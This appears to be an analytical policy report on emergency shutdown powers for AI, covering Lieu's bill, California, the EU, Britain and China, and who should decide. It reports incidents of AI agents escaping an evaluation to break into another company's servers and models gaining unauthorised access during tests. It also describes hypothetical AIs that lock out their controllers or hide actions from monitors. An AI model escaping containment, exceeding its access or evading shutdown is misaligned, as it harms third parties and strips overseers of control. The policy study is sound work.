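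The company would have to preserve the weights and its records of the system's activity, warn operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work. This outside check would be useful, since OpenAI found one more saved version of its research model ten days after the July alert. The Secretary would also have to report each order to Congress.

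A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. If Anthropic had been able to use this timetable in June, it would have had an answer by 19 June, 11 days before the Commerce Department withdrew its controls.

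The order has no time limit. Unlike a temporary restraining order, it could last until the Secretary lifted it or a court overturned it. The bill gives only the company a right to appeal. A hospital or business that lost service would have to persuade the company to challenge the order, or find other grounds to sue.

The maximum fine for disobeying an emergency order would be $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. How much that hurts depends on the company's size:

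| Annual revenue | Average revenue per day | A $20 million fine equals |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | nearly 15 days' revenue |
| $50 billion | $137 million | about three and a half hours' revenue |

The Secretary could fine a company only after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing, so the fine might have little influence on the first day. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal judge for an injunction. A very large company determined to keep its model running might therefore end up in the same court as it would without the new law, although the government would have a much clearer legal claim.

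### Who and what the bill covers

A system would count as covered technology if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If renting one AI chip costs $2.50 an hour, the threshold would be 40 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about 12 weeks. If the price halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before reaching the threshold. As prices fell, the bill would therefore stop covering some systems that it had once covered, even though they would be just as dangerous.

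The bill would cover a company that operated such a system or a product that includes one, offered the technology to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would not have to be the developer, so a large cloud company that sells access to someone else's model could be covered. A company that only rented out machines would not be covered, and the bill does not apply to electricity suppliers or colocation companies.

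The revenue test could exempt a developer's newest and most capable system. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so if "such technology" means that particular model, it would be exempt at least until the following January. Claude Fable 5 would have been exempt in June, as would any model that OpenAI had not yet released in July. CISA could avoid this by treating a company's whole family of models as one technology, and the bill requires it to revise both definitions within 90 days and then every year. It would be safer for Congress to settle the point itself, because a company fighting an order would certainly raise it.

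CISA could also revise the definitions to cover smaller operators. It would have to weigh the burden on small businesses against the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anyone operating a system purely for personal, academic or non-commercial use would remain exempt.

### The two incidents that prompted it

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the June export order and the July break-in. The text fits neither case well.

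Officials could give an order only if one of these had already happened:

1. The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system concealed a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

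Only the second requires any damage, so officials could act before anyone was hurt if, for example, a monitoring team caught a model in public use disabling its own safeguards. But good evidence that something terrible might happen would not be enough. Brad Carson, of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk". In the bill, that standard applies only to the graded framework CISA must consider, and an order requires an incident that has already happened.

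This probably rules out the June case. Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused known damage. Officials could argue that it pursued a goal Anthropic did not intend when Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards, but the researchers were testing it, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to find and fix it, and they might test less if every alarming result could lead to a government order. But the July attack began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this mismatch and notes that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems offered to outsiders.

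The government could reply that the break-in was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI had lost control of the environment by the time its agents reached Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had also not agreed to be part of any test. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the phrase must cover tests that fall short of the definition of red-teaming. OpenAI described the break-in as having happened during an internal evaluation. A judge could reasonably side with either party, and that uncertainty is awkward in a law meant for emergencies.

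California's 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, already has a narrower exclusion. It treats some deception by a model as a reportable incident unless it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. ExploitGym measured hacking ability, so under a similar rule OpenAI could have excused hacking inside the test but not an attack on another company. Congress could achieve much the same by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment.

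The bill would also struggle with the harder cases that a mild, targeted order is supposed to handle.

| Case | Could officials use the bill? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 bypass, June 2026 | Probably not | No completed incident, and the models were three days old |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Uncertain | It began in a test, with an unreleased model |
| Invented cyber operations agent on rented machines | Not usefully | The firm is too small, and the developer can't reach the copy |
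| Stolen weights running at a small cloud company | Not usefully | The thief and the host are outside the bill |
| Released model that hides its actions from a large developer | Yes | Somebody has to notice |

In the cyber operations case, CISA might require developers to keep the ability to stop licensed copies as well as their own. The bill refers to the covered technology "of such covered entity", which is vague enough to allow that reading. Such a requirement would give developers a strong reason to build a way to suspend copies before handing them to business partners. The colocation company, which could unplug the machines, would still receive no order under this bill.

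So the bill works best when a large company controls a released model, knows that something has gone wrong and will obey. But in those cases the company could also most easily have acted without an order. An order would still help if managers were hesitating over lost revenue, and it would make the decision easier to justify to angry customers.

### Other bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to introduce it again. His chances would probably be better the second time, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth most senior post, on 18 November, and the party takes control of the House in January.

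In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried in September to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the attempt failed. A single objection defeats such a request, so the failure reveals little about how many senators would support the bill in an ordinary vote.

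Kennedy's bill was one of three before the Senate that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. The other two were Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence and a broader safety bill from Josh Hawley. None had a date for a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for Congress to act before the November elections as "essentially shut".

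Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. It would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block releases would suit a case like Fable 5 better than Lieu's bill does, if officials found the flaw before release. It would not address dangers discovered once a model is in use, unless Congress also let officials withdraw models.

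### California's recommendations

California has moved faster than Congress but hasn't yet created a shutdown power either. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of frontier models to implement shutdown capabilities (California State Assembly analysis). He signed an executive order that revived the idea on 18 September 2026 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order didn't require an off switch, but it asked experts to consider one alongside independent audits (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

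Five days later Newsom appointed four experts: former White House technology official Jason Goldman and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), says the four would also consider placing independent inspectors inside AI companies.

California's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting the experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. They came out on 18 November, two months after the order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing a dangerous model and shutting it down if necessary, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

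Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state's power would apply when companies refused to contain a system themselves. Like the Brown University ladder, this puts voluntary action first, but officials would need to decide how long a company could delay before they treated it as refusing. In June, for example, Anthropic was still arguing with officials when the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

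Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. This improves on Lieu's bill, under which the switch might not be properly tested until an emergency. The state would license independent auditors and might assign them to companies, so that developers couldn't choose their own. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories. An auditor who depended on a developer for future work might be reluctant to report that the developer's off switch had failed a drill.

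The report also proposes rules that would apply outside emergencies. These would let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Many of the leading developers are based in California, so a state court could enforce an order against them wherever their machines were. But a company that wanted to keep operating outside California would almost certainly go to court to challenge an order that switched off its model nationwide.

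Congress could also override parts of the plan. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't include shutdown orders, so if Congress passed the bill as introduced, California might be able to order a shutdown but have trouble demanding the audits and reports it would use to decide when to order one. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but the new bill text had not appeared by the end of the month. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

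### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union already has a law that goes further than any in force in the United States. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can instead require the provider to comply with its legal duties, or to reduce a serious risk found by an official evaluation. It can therefore order less than full withdrawal, although the Act has no detailed list of steps like the one in Lieu's bill.

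Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Such a demand is formally a request under Article 93, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of fines at the highest rate in Lieu's bill.

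Article 93 suits a slow-moving danger better than an attack in progress. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding promises in place of an order, and the article has no separate emergency procedure with deadlines in hours. Withdrawal also applies only to the European market, so a developer could comply fully and keep running the model in Virginia, from where an agent could still attack a hospital in France. The Act generally excludes models that companies use only for research before putting them on the market, which would raise similar doubts to those about the American bill over whether it covers an incident like July's.

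Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The title raises the objection that superintelligences built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. The objection is partly fair, since a British minister can't switch off machines in Texas, but it is a weaker argument against being able to stop a copy in a British data centre, which could be the only copy attacking anyone that day. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers give directions to some data centres and other regulated companies on national security grounds. Ministers might be able to use that power against an AI system, although it was not designed for that purpose.

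China has made more formal preparations for AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and divide the work into preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

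*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) argues that this system still does too little to prevent catastrophes. Current rules make providers of public services register their models and pass a security assessment before release, but the assessments mostly concern content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks. Each frontier developer would also have to commit in advance to particular safeguards it would apply if a model showed a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

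The proposal would make companies decide in advance how they would respond, and OpenAI's failure to do so was one of its problems in July. But it mainly covers preparation and early warning, and Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. It would not give officials a new power to order a shutdown. Chinese officials may need such a power less than American officials do, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI already let regulators suspend a provider's service for serious violations. It is less clear whether they could recognise a loss of control quickly enough to use that power.

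### Reporting an incident in time

Officials cannot order a company to stop a system until they learn that something is wrong. Several laws and proposals set widely different deadlines for telling the government. The last two columns of the table apply these deadlines to the July incident, counting from two possible starting dates: 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

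| Rule | Status | Deadline | Due if the clock started on 5 July | Due if it started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 20 July | 4 August |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | 5 days | 10 July | 25 July |
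| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
| California's new recommendations | Proposed | 48 hours | 7 July | 22 July |

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. If the deadlines had run from the later starting date, every report would have arrived after the attack was over. Counting from the earlier date, officials would have received a warning before the attack began under the three shorter deadlines, but a week after it ended under a 15-day deadline. Fifteen days is enough time to write a careful report for investigators, but far too long for anyone who might need to issue an order. The European code sets a faster, two-day deadline for incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, and a faster deadline for the most urgent cases would be easy to add to Lieu's bill.

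The earlier starting date is generous, however, because on 5 July nobody outside OpenAI had suffered any known harm, and OpenAI's staff thought they were dealing with a misused software service. SB 53 covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and certain kinds of deception by a model, so OpenAI could plausibly have concluded that it had nothing to report. A 48-hour deadline would not have changed that. The California report also recommends expanding incident reporting, which could matter more than the shorter deadline if the new definition covered agents that escape a test but have not yet hurt anyone.

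Under a broader definition, officials would receive many more reports, most of them about trivial failures, and would need staff who could spot the serious ones within hours. In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which has long experience with wildfires and earthquakes but much less with AI agents.

Companies may also hesitate to report something that could lead to a shutdown or a lawsuit. Zhang and colleagues note that the European code tries to reduce this fear by stating that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Lieu's bill would exempt companies' nonpublic information from freedom of information requests, and California's SB 53 gives similar protection to reports made under it. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from developers that don't comply with SB 53.

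All of these duties fall on AI companies, which may learn of an incident after the victim does, as OpenAI did in July. California also lets members of the public report incidents, but none of these AI rules requires a victim or a hosting company to do so. If a victim keeps quiet to protect its reputation, officials might hear nothing until the developer works out what its model has done.

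## Misuse, mistakes and who should decide

A power to stop dangerous AI systems can also stop harmless ones. Officials or companies might use it against someone they dislike, attackers might gain control of it, and honest people might act on a false alarm. These risks apply to every measure, from closing one account to cutting off a building's electricity, and affect who should control it.

### Punishing a company, a rival or another country

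The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the obvious example for anyone worried about misuse by governments. The company was already fighting the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop limits on military use of its models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that no American company had received that label before. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back*, a briefing published by the law firm Faegre Drinker on 8 September 2026, reports that a court had struck it down.

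No court made such a finding about the June order itself. But Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The R Street Institute worries most about the precedent, because any later administration could use the same power against any company that became inconvenient, without demonstrating harm.

Supporters of a shutdown law can reply that the June order happened without one. If Congress rejects the AI Kill Switch Act, officials will still have export law, which contains no published test for when a model is too dangerous. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants the government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. A clear process won't stop a determined official from abusing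 the power, but it gives judges a standard for reviewing the official's conduct.

Narrow measures are easier to abuse quietly. Everyone who used Fable 5 could see that it had gone, but if officials pressured a developer to suspend one campaign group's account, hardly anyone would notice. The duty to record and justify a suspension should therefore cover narrow ones too.

A company could also raise an alarm to hurt a competitor. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the June shutdown began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary. Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. The competitor was Amazon, and sabotage is an unlikely motive because Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies its cloud computing, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown.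 Companies should be able to report dangerous flaws in each other's models, but in June officials acted on the report without asking an independent tester to check it.

States can also cut off other states. Allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems when they lost access to it, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In a memorandum a week earlier, the president had told American agencies to make sure that no company could, without the government's approval, disable an AI system their personnel depended on. Other governments would like the same protection against being cut off by Washington. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

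Christakis argues that the order wasn't deliberately aimed at Europe, but a French hospital using the models would still have lost service. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, writes that Chinese competitors gained ground during the episode. If foreign customers move to suppliers outside American control, the US government will be able to stop fewer systems in a real emergency.

### An off switch as a target

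The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an essay by lawyers and technologists, begins by imagining a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and is attacking the electricity grid. The AI has also changed the passwords on its own servers, so its human controllers can't get in. The essay argues that a compulsory kill switch wouldn't solve this problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. It recommends rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

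CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* explains how a switch could create such dangers. It describes a kill switch as a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in deliberately and defenders then have to guard. Banks, power grids and water systems are starting to rely on AI agents, so someone who took over the switch could disrupt many of them at once. The article concedes that the Clipper Chip is an imperfect comparison, because its flaw threatened the privacy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service.

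Attackers have targeted safety equipment. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Perez recounts that its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state, and that investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. AI agents can also obey the wrong person. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to delete its files, give him its administrator rights and shut itself down.

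The design determines how serious the danger is. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the controls with the companies and doesn't call for a shutdown button in Washington. Leading developers can shut down their systems now, as Anthropic showed in June, so anyone who broke into their controls could already cause an outage. A company that received a suspicious order could call the agency back on a known number, which might take ten minutes.

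The risk would grow if the government wanted direct access to save those ten minutes. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues for government switches because a regulator might need to stop several companies quickly and has no infrastructure for doing so. That gap is real, but one command that could stop several companies' models would be a far more valuable target than any single developer's controls. A tested list of emergency contacts would fill much of the gap with less risk.

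The essay's opening scenario is also a better argument for having several separate ways to intervene than for having none. A switch on the developer's servers would be useless once the AI had locked the developer out, but the data centre's staff could still disconnect the machines.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks the discussion is premature. He told NBC News that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to shut down, and he would rather require monitoring. Monitoring is necessary, because an off switch doesn't help with an intrusion nobody has noticed. After OpenAI disclosed its break-in, Anthropic searched its records and found three occasions since April when Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies during tests, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*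 (2026). But monitoring isn't enough without a clear duty to stop. OpenAI's staff let their evaluation continue after a monitoring alert.

### False alarms

People acting in good faith can also stop the wrong system. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, gives an idea of what defenders lost in June. In a single release, Mozilla's Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs found by an early version of Mythos. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and programmers had fixed 97 of the flaws. The model was clearly useful, but with so many flaws still unfixed, a two-week pause in finding more may have done limited damage. Some customers were less able to wait. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order, told the court that losing access was eroding its viability.

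Outages that coincide by chance can look like an attack. In November 2026, outages affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN within days of one another. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said an investigation had found no cyberattack and no coordinated operation by another country. If officials were under pressure to act before such an investigation finished, they could easily blame an AI system wrongly.

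Because real emergencies are rare, even a careful reviewer may cause more false shutdowns than justified ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials receive 1,000 alarms a year and two are real. A reviewer recognises 95 percent of real alarms and wrongly accepts 1 percent of false ones. The expected results are

998 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false shutdowns a year

2 × 0.95 = 1.9 justified shutdowns a year

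If a second, independent reviewer of the same quality also had to agree, false shutdowns would fall to about one every ten years, but the two reviewers would miss about 10 percent of real emergencies instead of 5 percent. This is a good trade if responders can slow the system down while the second reviewer works, but a much worse one otherwise.

Making a switch hard to use can also harm people. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure riders. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

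### Rasser's steps between inaction and shutdown

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) ask who triggers the switch under the proposed laws, what it shuts off, and when using it is justified. They call the current answers "dangerously unclear". The public may not wait for clearer ones. In a poll the paper cites, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

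The answers depend on one another. Officials who can slow one account for an hour need less evidence than officials who want to withdraw a model from everyone. Rasser builds this into a proposal that matches the response to the problem:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round a model's safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditions on its release, narrower access, more detailed logs |
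| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, compulsory repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, classified review, involvement of other agencies |

He wants Congress to give the decision to a new agency built on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The agency would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release. If there were a credible, acute threat, it could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour review. An independent tester would check the finding, and the agency would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline, and companies could go to court.

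Three days is a short time to examine a frontier model. Rasser answers that the agency would check one specific claim against test results it already had. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year.

The table alone wouldn't have settled the June dispute, because Anthropic would have put the bypass in the first row and officials would presumably have chosen the third or fourth. The independent check is the more important part of the proposal. It would also have given the government a reason to consider a repair before a worldwide withdrawal.

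Rasser's timetable suits a newly discovered flaw better than an attack in progress. The Hugging Face break-in lasted about 60 hours, so an agency that finished a 72-hour review before acting would have been too late. Someone would need the power to suspend the system first and complete the review afterwards.

Critics expect companies or politicians to capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the June process was already worse, because the outcome depended on which chief executive could reach which secretary. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, restrict moves between the agency and industry, and use several competing testers. The agency would run on public money and expire unless Congress renewed it. CAISI, the administration's own AI testing unit, needs more independence. Krikorian reports that the administration told it to stop publishing while carrying out the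 June order.

### Comparing the holders

| Holder | Knowledge | Speed | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and its users best | Minutes to hours after deciding | Loses money by stopping | Mostly lawsuits and regulators afterwards |
| Cloud or data centre company | Knows the customer and machines, but little about the computation | Minutes to hours after deciding | Wants to keep customers, and may compete with the developer | Contracts and courts |
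| Security agency | May have secret intelligence about attackers | Hours, as in June | May favour secrecy or political allies | Weak if the evidence stays secret |
| Independent regulator | Could compare tests from many developers | Up to 72 hours in Rasser's plan | May grow close to industry, or fear blame | Written findings, courts and the legislature |
| Court | Knows only what the parties present | About a day at best, after someone files | Little stake in the result | Published reasons and appeals |
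| International body | Depends on what governments share | Unknown, probably days or more | Members may protect their own companies | Mainly to governments |

The developer is the natural choice to decide in the first few minutes, but it shouldn't be the only judge of its own emergency. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI and found that even those with a threshold for stopping often let the regulated company decide whether it has crossed that threshold. Banks, hospitals and airlines may notice harm before the developer, but they usually can't inspect the model and have to rely on the developer's explanation. A regulator that took reports directly from these customers would depend less on the developer.

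Security agencies are most useful when the danger involves foreign attackers, because they may know things the developer doesn't. They are a poor choice for deciding how long a domestic company should stay shut down, since their evidence is often secret. An international body is unlikely to stop a fast attack, but it could check whether countries had kept to an agreed restriction, or hear a complaint from a country that another country had cut off.

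One workable arrangement is to divide authority by the length of the suspension. A developer or hosting company could suspend a system for up to 24 hours on limited evidence, a regulator could extend the suspension for several days, and anything longer would need a judge's approval. This would allow a fast first decision while subjecting each extension to a more independent check.

Perez also wants the law to require whoever controls each part of an AI system, including its servers and power supply, to keep the ability to stop that part. A public authority could then order them to stop it. Only seven of the instruments he surveyed contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart.

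### How a chemical plant decides to stop

Chemical plants and refineries have faced similar questions for decades. Shutting down abruptly can be as dangerous as waiting too long, so these plants use several layers of protection, which Perez describes.

Engineers decide in advance which readings are dangerous. If the pressure or temperature passes a limit, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to a safe state. In a common design, losing power or the sensor's signal has the same effect. Nobody has to wait for a manager or negotiate over the threshold while a tank is overheating.

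Trained operators can also shut the plant down. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. The rule separates noticing a danger from deciding what to do about it, and it protects employees who speak up.

Governments have slower powers for cases where the company won't act. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, if going to court isn't practical.

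An AI developer could copy much of this. Software could pause an agent that obtained unapproved credentials, any engineer could recommend a stop, and the person on call could order one without asking an executive. Automatic limits might have stopped the evaluation that OpenAI staff let continue, but a right to recommend a shutdown helps only if somebody recognises the danger.

The comparison is imperfect. Nobody can measure whether an agent is out of control as well as a gauge measures pressure. An agent may also exceed a limit through a series of steps that each look sensible. Unlike a chemical reaction, an agent could falsify its readings, so an automatic limit for AI, like a court, would need evidence the agent can't change.

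### Safeguards and the time they take

Some safeguards delay a response, while others require only money or preparation. The times below are rough estimates, except those from Rasser's plan and the court cases.

| Safeguard | Delay before responders can act |
|---|---|
| Published thresholds | None, and they may save hours of argument |
| Two authorisers | About 10 to 30 minutes if substitutes are available |
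| Automatic expiry | None |
| Independent review before acting | About one to three days |
| Independent review after acting | None |
| Compensation | None if officials settle claims later |
| Fallback systems | None if ready, hours or longer if not |
| Drills | None during the emergency |

In June, published thresholds would have let Anthropic and the government argue about the facts without also arguing about the standard. But people who know the exact limit can stay just below it. A law could also include a general power to act on unexpected dangers, with a shorter time limit and stricter review.

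**Requiring several authorisers** makes both abuse and error less likely, but requiring approval from two particular people is a mistake. Suppose each official has an 80 percent chance of answering within ten minutes, independently of the others. The chance that two named officials both answer in time is 64 percent. If any two of five officials could approve, the chance that at least two answer in time would be 99.3 percent. The officials should also have different bosses, unlike the three involved in declaring an incident under Lieu's bill, who all serve the president.

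Lieu's bill does not make shutdown orders expire automatically. Automatic expiry would not hinder officials at the start, and it would force them to justify a long shutdown. But it could let a dangerous system restart before investigators have finished, so officials need a way to renew the order by presenting new evidence.

Fast review interferes least with the response if the order stays in force during the review. A wrongly accused company loses time while it waits, so a deadline shorter than the five days in Lieu's bill would be reasonable for an order that affects hospitals or takes a whole model offline. A brief written statement of reasons might take an hour to prepare, and officials could send it just after the order.

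Compensating innocent customers for a shutdown would help them and give officials a reason to choose narrow measures. But if the money came from the agency's own budget, its officials might become afraid to act. If compensation cost a hypothetical $5 million a day, a 19-day shutdown would cost $95 million, more than the annual budget Rasser cites for a properly equipped CAISI. A separate public fund could pay customers instead, and the developer could repay the fund if its own negligence had caused the emergency.

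**Fallback systems** reduce the harm from justified shutdowns as well as false ones. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organisations to plan for losing their AI services. A hospital's backup AI should come from a different developer, because an order against a model could stop it on every cloud. Some work also needs a fallback that doesn't use AI. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. The water supply takes days to recover after the agent is stopped, so people need another source.

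**Drills** matter because people often fail to use a switch they already have. In February 2026, an escalator near Boston trapped a man, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two accidents are thin evidence, but Perez also cites a study which found that airline pilots abandon only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, even though the rules require it. An AI company's drill should test the switch and also have someone on call decide whether to stop a profitable service on incomplete evidence.
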